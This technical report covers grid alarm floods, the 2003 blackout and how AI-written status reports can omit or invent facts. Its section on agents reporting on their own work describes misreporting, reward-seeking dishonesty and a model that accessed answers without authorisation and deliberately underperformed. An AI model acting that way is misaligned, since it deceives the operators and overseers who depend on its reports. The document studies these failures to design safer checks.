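Alarm counts can swing even more on local distribution networks. Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Landscape*, studied alarms at OG&E, an Oklahoma utility. Many came from reclosers, breakers on local lines that open on a fault and close again automatically. One type of recloser produced 2,728 alarms in January 2023 and 184,782 in May. The paper attributes some sudden peaks in January to small, local weather events or lost communications.

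The highest counts come from AEMO in Australia. *Research Topic 3 CROF Stage 2 2023* (2023), a report by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, on work with EPRI and AEMO, covers a month with 22 million alarms. That averages about 500 a minute, with peaks of 3,500. Some peaks follow a grid disturbance, and others come from a faulty sensor or program.

*Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* (Kelly, 2024) reports on the next stage of the work, which used 8.8 million alarm records from two months of 2023. Most of the records concerned computer systems, communications and other matters that were not real alarms, and AEMO's EMS hides low-priority records from operators. Anyone who claims that a tool "cut alarms by 90%" therefore needs to say whether the reduction was from the raw log or the operator's list.

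A flood of 400 alarms in ten minutes is well within this range. An operator who needs five seconds to read each alarm would read 120 and leave 280 unread, even without stopping to answer the phone or switch equipment.

### The alarms that MISO's operators missed

On 14 August 2003, MISO received alarms for breaker trips on FirstEnergy's grid, but its operators missed them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, each alarm identified a breaker, and an operator had to look up which line or other equipment it belonged to. Unless MISO monitored that line individually, the operator then needed a second look-up to link the line to one of the flowgates that MISO watched. Clicking on the alarm brought up none of this information.

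MISO's software could have done the first look-up itself, but the program that works out which lines are connected, called the topology processor, was not yet set up to recognise a lost line. When the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, MISO's screens showed changes in breaker positions but not the words "line lost". Staff discovered the trip that evening, when they reviewed the breaker log after the blackout.

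The loss of the Hanna-Juniper line at 15:32 overloaded equipment that MISO did monitor. The overload set off alarms, and MISO's operators were on the phone to FirstEnergy within about four minutes. They acted on an alarm that described a problem, after missing a breaker alarm that they had to decode. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because an overload is also more urgent than a breaker change.

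The translation from breakers to lines is simple enough for fixed code. In many large substations, each end of a line connects to the grid through two breakers. If a₁ and a₂ are the breakers at one end and b₁ and b₂ those at the other, the rule is

line out of service = (a₁ open and a₂ open) or (b₁ open and b₂ open)

A fault normally opens all four breakers, so the single message "Harding-Chamberlin 345-kV line out of service" replaces four. One open breaker does not disconnect the line, so an operator who saw a single breaker alarm would have to check the others to know whether the line was lost.

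MISO's operators also got too much information from their contingency analysis, which listed several hundred probably unsound violations at around 15:00. Even a correct list of that length would have been hard to use. Reading 300 violations at five seconds each takes 25 minutes, and only 26 minutes passed between the loss of the first main line and the second. The Task Force reports that MISO's operators discussed some of the FirstEnergy violations with PJM, but it found no indication that they dealt with the real violation that arose after 15:05.

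A program can shorten such a list considerably by grouping entries by the overloaded line. Each entry pairs a component that might fail with another that would then overload, so a line already close to its limit can appear in dozens of entries, one for each failure that would push it over. The program can replace these with a single statement, such as "Star-Juniper would overload after any of 40 failures; the worst is the loss of Hanna-Juniper" (the count is invented). It should also put first any overload large enough to trip more equipment.

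### Methods for cutting a flood, in order

Before any program filters alarms, engineers have to decide which messages are alarms. Bhatt and colleagues recommend sending messages that need action to the alarm window, messages that help the operator understand the state of the grid to a second window, and messages about equipment maintenance straight to the staff concerned. A utility can do this without replacing or upgrading its EMS.

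Hemmati and colleagues applied this sorting to OG&E's two kinds of recloser. Experts and senior operators reviewed 102 types of message and kept nine as alarms. When the team applied the new priorities to five months of logged data, the number of alarms fell by between 60% and 99.4%, depending on the month and the type of recloser. But none of the nine indicates a lost communication link, so an operator who watched only the main window would not learn that a recloser had stopped reporting. Single communication alarms are usually noise, but the main window needs a count of devices that have stopped reporting.

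The operator's list can omit messages that a value has returned to normal, but programs must still receive them. Otherwise, a summary could describe a line as out of service long after it had come back.

The first filter should remove chattering alarms, which a standard rule used by CSIRO defines as those appearing more than six times in a minute. By that rule, 77% of AEMO's alarms in the month were chattering. If the same share applied to the flood of 400, removing them would leave 92 alarms. An operator could read those in under eight minutes, though they would still be about nine times the flood threshold. The share may be quite different in a storm, but no other single step is likely to remove as many alarms.

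Engineers can also stop chatter at its source with a short delay, so that an alarm sounds only if the condition lasts. In one month at OG&E, voltage regulators logged more than a million alarms that cleared too quickly to appear on the operators' screens. Some brief events are real, however. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the Star-South Canton line touched a tree, tripped and reclosed at 14:27, 15:38 and 15:41, then tripped for good seconds after the third time. A delay long enough to ignore a breaker that opens and recloses would have hidden the first sign of the tree, more than an hour before the line was lost. Delays therefore suit measurements that hover around a limit, but not breakers on main lines. A chattering point should also remain on the screen as a single entry, with its present state and the number of changes.

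**Shelving** temporarily removes an alarm from the active list. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of papers from the 1990s describes how National Power, a British electricity generator, automatically shelved an alarm when it occurred for the tenth time in five minutes. The company also showed repeated alarms at their existing position on the display instead of adding new lines. Both techniques keep the list short, but shelving an alarm can hide a later, genuine problem at the same point, and a repeat halfway down a list is easy to overlook. No one should be able to shelve a must-carry warning, and any other shelved alarm needs an expiry time and a place on a visible list. Oracle's *Using the Alarm Displays* describes utility software that provides a list of shelving events.

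The next filter is **suppression by plant state**, which hides alarms that are irrelevant given the current state of the equipment. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* describes the aim as having the right number of alarms for the current circumstances. For example, a transformer that is out of service for maintenance does not need a low-voltage alarm. This method works only if the recorded state is correct. If an operator entered "out of service" last week and nobody changed it when the transformer returned, its alarms will stay hidden while it is carrying power.

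Kelly describes a related problem with planned outages. A breaker that opens as part of scheduled work is not an incident, so the Australian prototype checks the outage schedule and shows the operator when an opening may be linked to planned work. This is safer than hiding the alarm, because a breaker scheduled to open at some time between 09:00 and 17:00 could still open unintentionally at 14:00.

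A common form of suppression hides a "high" alarm while the "very high" alarm for the same value is active. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists it as a standard technique. It could have left the operators at Ernestinovo with no active alarm in 2021, because the software there raised an alarm only when the current crossed a level. If the current had risen past the upper level and then dipped just below it, the upper alarm would have cleared. The hidden lower alarm would not have sounded again, because the current had never dropped below the lower level. When the upper alarm clears, the program must therefore restore the lower one if its condition still holds.

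**Grouping by topology** uses the map of the grid to collect related alarms. When a line trips, the breakers, relays and voltage meters at both ends all send messages, which the program can put under one heading. CSIRO's *Australian Research in Power System Transformation Topic 3* (2025), which draws on observation of AEMO's operators and workshops with them, recommends grouping duplicate or cascading alarms and briefly explaining why they are related. The main risk is grouping two separate faults in the same substation. A group should take the priority of its most serious alarm, show how many alarms it contains and reopen with a fresh signal if a new must-carry warning joins it.

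Once alarms are in groups, a program can try to **identify the first event**, since that often shows the operator where to look. It needs accurate times to do so. SCADA polls substations in turn, and a message that arrives first may describe something that happened second. Suppose the system polls two substations every T seconds, at unrelated moments, and an event occurs at one of them d seconds before an event at the other. If the program sorts by arrival, the chance that it gets the order wrong is

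P(wrong order) = (1 − d/T)² / 2

With a ten-second polling cycle, this is 18% for events four seconds apart and about 40% for events one second apart, as two of the large trips in Spain were. Substation equipment can timestamp each event itself, which solves the problem if the clocks agree. Kelly's team found that the times in AEMO's databases did not match and had to align them by hand. Without reliable times, the report should describe these events as "within the same ten seconds" and not identify which came first.

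Even if the program identifies the first event correctly, that event may not have caused every later alarm. A second fault can happen by coincidence during the same flood, so the program should attach a later alarm to the first event only if the map of the grid connects them.

### What machine-learning classifiers have achieved

Programs that learn from past alarms are best added after these fixed rules are in place. EPRI gave similar advice to Transgrid, an Australian transmission company, describing alarm management as a way to structure the data, reduce alarm volumes and prepare for intelligent alarm processing later. Results from EPRI's work with CSIRO and AEMO show why accuracy figures for these programs need careful reading.

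The 2023 project trained a neural network to detect chattering alarms and reports 89% accuracy on a month of real data. The correct answers came from the fixed rule of six alarms a minute, so the network was trained to reproduce a rule the team already had. The argument for using the network was speed, since it processed the test data in 145 seconds, while the rule took 45 minutes to label the month. But the rule already processes alarms almost a thousand times faster than they arrive, so a control room would gain nothing from the extra speed, and about one in nine of the network's classifications would be wrong.

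The same project tested a network for spotting sudden rises in the alarm rate. A spike was a minute in which the rate was at least three standard deviations above its recent average:

| | Network reported a spike | Network reported no spike |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 214 | 71 |
| No spike | 1 | 8,505 |

The network found 75% of the spikes, which is the figure that matters to an operator. It missed two of the ten spikes that were at least 11 standard deviations above average. Overall, it was right in 99.2% of the 8,791 minutes, but spikes are so rare that a program that never reported one would have been right in 96.8%.

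Alarm rates are also an unreliable sign of trouble. Kelly's team found in AEMO's records that some major incidents had caused no large rise in alarms. One was an event on 8 June 2023 that AEMO classed as "non-credible", meaning too unlikely to plan for routinely. The team therefore used the operators' incident logs to label the alarms that belonged to each incident.

They used these labels to train a second network to identify alarms that were part of an incident. Its inputs were five features, including the alarm's location, category and priority. The training set had 3,271 alarms, of which 262 belonged to incidents. On a test set of 82 alarms, the network was about 93% accurate.

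That corresponds to 76 correct answers and six errors. Only 16 of the 82 alarms belonged to incidents, so a program that dismissed every alarm would have scored 80%. Kelly does not say how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed incident alarms, so the network may have missed none of the 16 or as many as six. With so small a sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%. Kelly acknowledges this limitation and says the model needs more labelled data.

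A more promising feature of the prototype is that, for each alarm it connects to an incident, it displays the most similar past incident and a measure of the similarity in less than a second. An operator can then check whether the comparison makes sense. The prototype ran on AEMO's systems with real archived data, though not in live operation. A classifier like this is better suited to adding information to alarms than to removing them from the list, especially since a new kind of failure will have no close match in the archive.

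### What a language-model summary could lose

Unlike fixed rules, a language model can connect an alarm to a paragraph in the operating instructions or explain in plain words why 40 messages belong together. Kelly reports that an early prototype of aLLarMa could not handle questions in the user's own words. Models have improved a great deal since then and will make fewer mistakes, but even a few can cause a problem during an alarm flood.

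Suppose 8 of the 400 alarms are important and a summary keeps each one with a probability of 99%. The next section looks at how often models really omit things. If omissions are independent, the chance that the summary keeps all eight is

0.99⁸ = 0.923

So 7.7% of reports omit at least one important alarm. In a six-hour storm with a new report every ten minutes, that would be nearly three of the 36 reports.

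Omissions may not be independent. A model might ignore the last part of a long input and lose several alarms together. In the extreme case, it would keep all eight alarms in 99 reports out of 100 and lose all eight in the other one. Fewer reports would be faulty than if the omissions were independent, but each faulty report would be much more dangerous.

A program that picks out listed alarms by a fixed rule is a more relevant comparison for the model than an operator who reads alarms at random, since operators can sort by priority. An operator who read 120 of the 400 alarms at random would see only two or three of the eight important ones, so a summary that kept 99% of them would be a great improvement. But if the eight are on the program's list, it finds all of them every time. It can still fail because of a bug or a gap in the list, but that failure is repeatable, so engineers can find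 and correct it.

Suppose a report must include eight important alarms, and a utility will accept a language model losing any of them in at most one report in 10,000. The model could then omit each alarm only about once in 80,000 times. To be 95% confident that the model is this reliable, the utility would have to test it on around 240,000 important alarms without a single omission.

### A separate path for must-carry warnings

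These figures lead to the main design rule for an AI status report. Fixed code displays the warnings that the report must include, and the language model may group and explain only the rest.

The code compares incoming alarms, measurements and breaker positions with the list of must-carry warnings. When it finds a match, it fills in a template that engineers wrote and displays the warning in a reserved part of the screen. The warning does not pass through the model, so it still appears if the model is slow, wrong or unavailable.

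The model can receive a copy of these warnings, because it may need them to explain other alarms. Its text appears below the warnings, labeled as AI-written. The model may refer to the warnings but not replace, reorder or close them. Ordinary code should also block the model's text if it contains a phrase such as "no significant alarms" while a must-carry warning is active.

The report must account for every alarm it received. For the flood of 400, the count might look like this, with invented figures apart from the 77% share of chattering alarms:

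| What happened to the alarm | Number |
|---|---|
| Shown in full as a must-carry warning | 8 |
| Repeat from one of four chattering points, each shown as one line | 308 |
| Grouped under one of the must-carry warnings | 46 |
| Communication alarm from one substation, shown as one line | 22 |
| Left out of the summary | 16 |
| **Total received** | **400** |

The operator has 13 lines to read, which takes about a minute, and can see that the summary left out 16 alarms. Fixed code must count the alarms, because a model that missed an alarm could also leave it out of its own total. If the counts do not add up to the total in the alarm log, the program should remove the summary and show the ordinary list.

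Operators should be able to reach the alarms behind each line, and the complete list, in one step. MISO's operators could not do this in 2003. CSIRO's 2025 work with AEMO sets a stricter standard for the most important information. Under its "Zero-click to Critical" principle, operators should not have to search for that information at all. Must-carry warnings need to meet this standard, so they should never sit behind a tab, a scroll bar or a question that the operator has to think of asking.

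A model may also detect an unusual combination of minor alarms that the fixed list does not cover. The design can therefore let the model add warnings but never remove any. Its additions belong in a separate area, clearly marked as suggestions, with a limit on their number so that they don't become a second flood.

The must-carry area could also overflow. If 5% of the 400 alarms had the highest priority, the target share in industry standards, the operator would face 20 of them, and in a cascade there could be far more. The code then has to group them by fixed rules, for example "12 lines out of service in the Cleveland area", with the highest-voltage lines first and the full list beside it. The count has to update as each line trips. A model might write a more readable summary, but it could also omit a line that has tripped.

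## Errors that a language model adds to a report

A language model can turn complete, current and correctly flagged alarms into a false report. Suppose that at 15:06 on the day of the 2003 blackout a model had received four sound facts. The Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05 while carrying 44% of its rating, nobody knows why, voltages around Cleveland are low but within limits, and a repair crew thinks the line may be back by 16:00. (The crew is fictional.) The model could add five kinds of error:

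| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a fact | "Voltages around Cleveland are low but within limits." |
| Inventing a fact | "MISO has confirmed the loss of the line." |
| Getting a number or time wrong | "The line tripped at 14:05." |
| Supplying a cause the data do not show | "The line tripped because of an overload." |
| Stating an uncertain finding firmly | "The line will be back by 16:00." |

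A program that checks the report's numbers against the data would catch only the wrong time. An operator who believed the false cause would look for excess load and have no reason to ask about trees, which were about to cause two more lines to fail.

### How often models make these errors

Recent evaluations of grid assistants mostly score database queries and numbers, and do not show how often a current model omits an important alarm when many arrive at once. The closest figure is from Mylonas and colleagues, who tested an assistant for the Greek grid. Of 315 answers that had to present particular facts, 18 failed. In 11, the model had looked up the wrong data. In the other seven, it had retrieved the right information but left it out, listing the tables it had searched instead of the names the search returned.

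Seven failures in 315 is a rate of 2.2%. If a model dropped each alarm independently at that rate, about one in six reports with eight important alarms would omit at least one of them. This rate is a weak guide to newer models, though, because all seven failures came from one type of task and the model tested, Mistral-Nemo 12B, is small.

In the same study, when the researchers removed the control software around the model, it still chose the right tool in 95% of 186 routine runs, but 94 of those runs produced quantities that the data did not support. When they removed only the program that summarises results for the model and the one that checks its answers, unsupported quantities appeared in 9 of 132 runs. The model was the same each time, so the error rate depended heavily on the software around it.

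Newer models interpret grid data better but still make serious mistakes. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 engineering questions without tools. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 73.5% correctly. It identified limit violations correctly in 62.5% of 40 cases, compared with 32.5% for the earlier GPT-5.1. An answer failed if it missed a violation, reported a false one or named the wrong component.

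Those questions can require a power-flow calculation, so they are harder than summarising alarms that an EMS has already checked against limits. But they resemble the task of a model that has to work out from raw measurements whether anything is wrong. GPT-5.4 answered 28 of 40 questions about network connections correctly on its own, and 39 when it was also given verified network data.

The benchmark also tested whether models give a firm answer without enough information. The ten models' responses were correct 41% of the time on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, compared with 78% on similar answerable questions. Many of the models are small, and GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% on the two groups of questions combined. The instructions did not encourage models to decline to answer, so a better prompt might raise these scores.

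The closest work on unsupported causes comes from cloud computing. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six models alerts from failing computer systems, with a map of how the components depend on one another, and asked them to trace each failure to its origin. From 48,000 simulated failures, they listed 16 common reasoning errors. Cloud and grid failures can both set off alarms far from the original fault, so models should also find grid failures hard to trace. Their error rates may differ, though, because a program can test a suspected electrical cause against the physics of the grid.

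Sample answers from Akhtar and colleagues' battery tool show three of the errors. One question was how long a point on the network had spent within and outside its voltage limits, but the answer gave only the time outside. It put that time at "about 1000 seconds", or nearly seventeen minutes, but the underlying count combined one-second samples from all three phases of the supply. If all three phases were low at the same time, the voltage was outside its limits for little more than six minutes.

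In another answer, the query results showed that low voltage coincided with batteries supplying more reactive power than their controls called for. The model recommended retuning the controls to reduce the excess "and associated voltage excursions", as if the excess had caused the low voltage. It is at least as plausible that the low voltage caused the excess, since these controls respond to low voltage by supplying reactive power. The tool used gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and a newer model might avoid some of these mistakes.

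Language models have had better results turning questions into database queries. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026), from PNNL, which also built ChatGrid, describes a tool that answers questions about heatwaves and cold spells that affect the grid. In tests with GPT-4.1, PNNL found that all 64 questions produced correct queries and that 98.4% worked from start to finish. A perfect score on 64 questions is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 4.6%. The developers had also arranged the data in three tables to make the queries reliable.

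A high accuracy figure may also apply to only one part of a system. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that turns readings from a reactor test rig into advice for operators. The reported error of 1.42 kelvin applies to the program that predicts temperatures and does not measure the accuracy of the advice.

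The table sets out what four of these evaluations can support:

| Evaluation | What it measured | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mylonas and colleagues | Choice of tool, source of each number, presence of required facts | Accuracy of the model's surrounding commentary; use by operators |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Whether 20 queries ran (all did) and fetched the intended data (19 did) | Accuracy of the written answers |
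| PNNL | Correct queries and complete runs on set questions | Performance on live alarms |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Engineering answers, mostly without tools | Summaries of alarms |

### The three designs compared

The same five errors can enter each of the three tool designs, but at different points:

| Error | Summary design | Query design | Solver design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model skips an alarm in its input | A narrow query excludes the record, or the model leaves it out of the answer | The agent does not run the study that would show the problem, or reports only part of the result |
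| Invention | The model adds an event | The records are real, but the model adds something when it words the answer | The agent gives a result without running the program |
| Wrong number or time | The model miscopies or miscalculates a value | The value is correct for a different line, day or hour | The value is correct for a different study |
| Unsupported cause | The model treats the earlier alarm as the cause of the later one | The model treats two matching records as cause and effect | The model guesses, although the program could have tested the cause |
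| Too much certainty | A short alarm list becomes "no problems" | An empty result becomes "no problems" | A partial study becomes "N-1 secure" |

The summary design gives the model the most room for mistakes, but it also gives the model alarms that nobody thought to ask about, which a query tool does not. Only the solver design can establish whether the grid is N-1 secure, and only if the agent runs the right study and reports it accurately. A utility can combine the designs, for example by letting a model summarise minor alarms while taking every statement about N-1 security from a solver.

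### EPRI's claim about hallucinations

EPRI says the guardrails in aLLarMa, its query tool, "eliminate hallucinations." That claim is easiest to defend if "hallucination" means an invented reading, because a database query can return only stored records. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026), which describes a similar query method for plant drawings, adds that the database will reject a malformed query instead of returning wrong data.

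Mylonas and colleagues tested a strict design in which the model can refer to each number only by a label, and fixed software inserts the number into the text. Across four models, every number was supported in all 796 runs that ended in an answer. In aLLarMa, the model words the answer itself, so it can still miscopy a figure or add a cause.

Neither design prevents the model from making a valid query for the wrong thing. In the main test on the Greek grid, the model chose the wrong data or settings in 11 of 310 routine runs, but all 11 answers contained only true numbers. Five used a similar but wrong dataset, such as solar output when the question was about wind. Two started on the wrong day, three simulated the wrong hour, and one returned the default number of notifications instead of the three requested.

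The consequences could be serious in a control room. Had FirstEnergy's alarms been working, a query at 15:10 for "alarms between 14:00 and 15:00" would have correctly omitted the Harding-Chamberlin line, which tripped at 15:05. The Greek system prints the source and settings with each answer, so a careful reader could notice such a mismatch. The researchers have not yet tested whether operators notice it.

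A database also protects against invented facts only if the model cannot write to it. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes a system in which the model can supply facts missing from the database. The system labels these facts as model-derived and stores them for later questions. A correct query can then return something the model made up, and only the label shows where it came from. Shah and colleagues test aLLarMa on "modification" as well as retrieval, so a utility should ask what the model can change. The model should have read-only access to any records that feed a status report.

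EPRI is more cautious about language models in general. In December 2025 it released a benchmark of power-industry questions that covers 35 domains, according to EPRI Journal. EPRI found that accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50% in some cases and that expert oversight "remains imperative", the American Public Power Association reports. The benchmark measured models' accuracy on industry questions and did not test aLLarMa, so it doesn't disprove the claim. Newer models may well score higher.

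To support the claim that aLLarMa "eliminates hallucinations", EPRI would need to publish separate figures for how often its queries run successfully, how often they return the right records, and how often the written answer matches those records. The tests of the battery tool covered only the first two. On present evidence, "prevents invented records" would be a fairer description.

### Agents that report on their own work

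In a solver tool, the agent that chooses and runs a study often also writes the report on it. That report can be wrong even when the program's calculations are right, and the agent can report a result without running the program. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which is separate from Argonne's GridMind, describes a tool for assessing new connections to the grid. When someone asked how much load one point on a standard test grid could take, the model answered about 127 MW without running the program that calculates the limit. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The tool therefore sends such questions directly to the program, bypassing the model, and scans other answers for numbers without a source.

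An agent can also misdescribe an action it has just taken. In *GridAnchor* (2026), a small language model acts as a dispatcher and reports its actions to other agents. Over 52 test days, 0.38% of its steps included a false message, or about one every two or three days. Nearly all of these messages gave a total for curtailment (cuts in power plants' output) that did not match the dispatcher's own action. A separate verifier flagged all 18 of these false totals. More than a third of the dispatcher's false messages passed on an error from a forecasting agent.

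An agent can also claim more than its tests support. Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to find the best places for small generators on a local network and let it test up to ten options with a power-flow program. It found the best arrangement in 28 of 40 cases, compared with 8 of 40 without the program. In the other 12, it never tested the best option. A report on those cases could accurately describe its choice as the "best of the options tested", but "this is the best location" would be false even if all the program's figures were correct.

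A claim of success needs the same care. Rojas and colleagues show a grid-repair agent ending a run with the message "Network repaired". They tested a simpler version, which proposed a repair in a single step, by applying the repair to a network model and running the power flow. A status report should use the result of such a test and disregard the agent's message.

Dividing work among several agents can weaken the checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight more.

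With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the program's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 for two other models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix the problem once they noticed it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap.

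Better models did not consistently remove the problem. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on either task. The most reliable fix was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and giving every agent a written safety specification.

The study measured what the agents built and did not score the accuracy of their reports. It also used only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals. But a grid tool could easily share the weakness. If one agent prepares the forecast, another runs the power flow and a third writes the report, each could describe its own part correctly without any of them checking that all three used the same hour.

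Training can also encourage a model to present its work as successful. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of this training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader favoured finishing a task over being honest, and a second copy on documents claiming the opposite.

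The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so further training had made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

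These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the models that utilities can buy. The 9% figure is encouraging because it suggests that a grader known to reward honesty can lead to more honest behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a newer model, a Claude Mythos model, that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

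A utility could accidentally create a similar incentive by tuning a reporting tool on reviewers' satisfaction with its reports. Reviewers may prefer a confident report of a completed study to a report that the program found no solution. Scoring each report against the program's output would remove most of that incentive.

Asking the agent to explain how it reached a finding is a weak check. *Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (2026) compares the data that models report using with the data that influenced their answers. Under difficult conditions, the models' accounts could make their use of the data look better than it was. Targeted correction improved both their performance and their use of the data.

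Errors can also build up when an agent works in repeated rounds. EPRI's study assistant, Raphson, can run an agent in a loop, with each round starting from the files and progress left by the previous one. If an early round wrongly records a simulation problem as solved, later rounds may build on that record. EPRI lists decision auditing among Raphson's main objectives. Auditing should help an engineer find such a mistake if the audit trail includes the simulation program's own output.

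### Taking the finding from the program

The remedy is to take each finding in the status report directly from the analysis program's output, never from the agent's account of it. A contingency analysis program can record the time of the grid data it used, how many failures it had to test, how many it solved and which limits those failures would break. Fixed code fills in a template from that record, as with must-carry warnings, and keeps the agent's comments separate. The agent may still request extra studies.

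Suppose an agent reports: "I ran the full contingency analysis and found no violations. The grid is N-1 secure." The program's record shows that it solved only 388 of 400 cases. (These figures are invented.) The template would produce a very different message:

> N-1 SECURITY IS UNKNOWN. The program used grid data from 15:10 to test 388 of 400 single failures and found no violations. It found no solution for the other 12, including the loss of the Hanna-Juniper line.

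"No violations" was true of the cases the program solved. The 12 it did not solve could be the most dangerous, because a power-flow program may fail to find a solution when the grid would have no stable state.

The agent should not control which essential studies run. A fixed schedule should start the contingency analysis, using a list of failures that engineers have approved. Otherwise an agent could leave out a difficult case and truthfully report that every case it tested had passed. When an agent reports that it has fixed a problem, the code should rerun the power flow and contingency analysis before the report changes.

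The system also has to keep the results of failed runs. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, cautions against ignoring a program's warnings or presenting an exploratory run as a conclusion. It recommends keeping the settings, outputs, convergence logs and failed runs. With those records, an engineer can see whether an agent ran a study five times with different settings and reported only the one that passed.

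Meng and colleagues also point out that code can run correctly and still solve a different problem from the intended one. Each finding should therefore state the question the program answered, including the time of the data, the part of the grid and the failures tested. Fixed code can copy those details from the program's input file and compare them with the approved study. If they differ, the report should leave out the finding and show which setting was wrong.

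## Helping operators question the report

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's control room took at least a dozen phone calls between 14:32 and 15:56 that pointed to trouble on its own grid. The operators discounted most of them because their screens showed nothing wrong. An AI status report that described the grid as normal would have given them one more reason to discount the calls. A control room that uses AI status reports therefore needs ways to keep its operators checking the reports and listening to other people.

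### The calls FirstEnergy received

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the calls from recordings and logs. These are the main ones:

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, the neighbouring grid operator | The Star-South Canton line tripped and reclosed at 14:27 |
| 15:19 | AEP | A relay at the site confirms the trip |
| 15:35 | Mansfield power plant | Voltage spikes and an alarm on the generator |
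| Soon after 15:35 | FirstEnergy's eastern control centre, in Pennsylvania | Fault recorders have started; has something happened near the Perry nuclear plant? |
| 15:36 | Perry nuclear plant | A spike on the main transformer, and meters still swinging |
| 15:36 | MISO, the reliability coordinator | Losing the Hanna-Juniper line would overload the Star-Juniper line |
| 15:42 | Perry | More voltage swings; the plant may not stay connected |
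| 15:45 | AEP | Star-South Canton is out, and other lines are overloaded |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree has caused a fault on a 345-kV line |
| 15:46 | Perry | The plant is close to tripping |
| 15:56 | PJM, AEP's reliability coordinator | The Sammis-Star line seems to be above its emergency rating |

When AEP first called, FirstEnergy's operator replied that nothing had shown up at their end of the line. FirstEnergy's operators discussed the call at 14:51 and were uneasy, but they found no evidence in their own control room and let it drop. At 15:19 FirstEnergy told AEP that without an alarm there was no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own correct records as a "fluke". An operator who read out a false all-clear from an AI status report over the phone could mislead a neighbour in the same way.

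At 15:41 a FirstEnergy operator still thought the trouble was probably on a local network or "somebody else's problem". The company later said that MISO's call had led it to discover the loss of its first main line, but the Task Force found nothing in the logs or transcripts to support this.

The operators also rarely told one another what they had heard, which the Task Force considered the most important reason nobody put the clues together. One of them worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log. A voltage spike at one power plant is harder to explain away when the operator also knows about two calls about a tripped line.

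NERC judged that the operators would have been more receptive to these calls if they had known their alarms had failed. They could also have warned MISO and the neighbouring companies to watch FirstEnergy's grid more closely, although no procedure required them to.

The last calls suggest that this knowledge would have helped only partly. At least one operator knew about the alarms by 15:42, and the control room accepted AEP's report at 15:45. But when PJM called at 15:56, FirstEnergy still believed the main problem was outside its grid. "AEP must have lost some major stuff," one of its staff said.

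### How much a silent screen should count

A short calculation shows why the state of the alarms matters so much. Say that AEP's call alone would make an operator 90% sure that the line had tripped, which is odds of 9 to 1. A working alarm system misses one trip in 100, and q is the chance that the alarms are dead. (These figures are invented.) If the screen shows no alarm, the odds become

odds of a trip = 9 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.01]

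| Chance that the alarms are dead | Chance that the line tripped, given the call and the silent screen |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% |

FirstEnergy's operators wrongly assumed that their alarms were working, so it was reasonable for them to doubt callers whose reports conflicted with their screens. Telling them to trust their neighbours more would not have solved the problem, because they needed a reason to doubt the screens.

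If an operator initially sees a 1% chance that the alarms have failed, a credible call that contradicts the screen raises it to about 8%. That chance is high enough to justify a heartbeat test, which takes seconds.

An AI report written from the same alarm list as the operator's screen adds no evidence, but the operator may still count the screen and the report as two independent sources that outweigh a caller who contradicts them.

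### What experiments show about reliance

Psychologists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly with pilots' tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people track a target and manage fuel in a simulated flight while an automatic system monitored the instruments. They were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they were very good at catching failures regardless of the system's reliability. Control-room operators also answer phones, switch equipment and arrange repairs, so the result with several tasks probably applies better to them.

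In *Automation*, Skitka describes how she and Kathleen Mosier measured what people miss when an aid stays silent. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, which together contained 100 test events. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41%, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time, even though they didn't think the aid was perfect. On average they believed it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

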